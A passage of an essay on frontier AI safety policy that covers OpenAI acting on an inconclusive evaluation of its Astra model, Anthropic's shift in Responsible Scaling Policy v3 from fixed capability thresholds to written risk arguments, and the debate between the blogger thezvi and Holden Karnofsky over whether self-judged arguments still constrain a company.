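OpenAI acted on an inconclusive result here, as Anthropic had with Opus 4. But a Critical model requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, so the most useful warning would have come before Astra had the ability. The evaluations found it only after OpenAI had built the model. The published account doesn't mention any earlier forecast that Astra would reach the Critical level.

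### From fixed tests to written arguments

Ambiguous results were one reason Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The company had expected its thresholds to produce agreement about risk. If a model clearly crossed one, Anthropic would adopt stronger safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. But it found that models approached the thresholds without definitively passing them. Although Anthropic could still take precautions itself, its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

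Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to testing. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards planned for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It relies largely on written arguments about risk instead of fixed tests, and Anthropic publishes these arguments in its Risk Reports.

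The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a "strong argument" is not a standard unless someone independent judges it. Anthropic judges its own arguments, and under the industry-wide version OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would presumably each judge theirs. In his view, the old safety levels constrained the company because it had to adopt the safeguards or openly admit that it hadn't, whereas a company that only has to convince itself can always do so when enough money is at stake. He also regrets the loss of the effective-compute checkpoints and of any fixed requirement before a release.

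Holden Karnofsky, who has defended the new policy for Anthropic, argues that it keeps the old one's main purposes. He says it still pushes the company to reduce risks, tries out practices that others could adopt, and builds a common understanding of the dangers. He also thinks it helps that a Risk Report can't block a release, because its writers then have less reason to play down what they find. The policy requires external review only in some circumstances, and he says that the process is still experimental and the stakes are high. thezvi doesn't think the new policy preserves those purposes, but he viewed the reports more favourably after learning that Anthropic must also analyse each significantly more capable model. He also concedes that a government could abuse the power to reject safety arguments.

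Anthropic has a good case against fixed tests. No score on a quick biology test could have settled whether Opus 4 was dangerous, and a precise buffer is misleading if nobody can estimate new elicitation or growth to within a factor of two. But the critics are right to defend the old policy's rule that an inconclusive result leads to stronger safeguards. That rule didn't depend on accurate forecasts, and it protected the public when the forecasts failed. Anthropic could preserve the rule in a written argument by giving a figure and an error for each term in the condition, and by stating in advance what it will do if the sum comes too close to the threshold.
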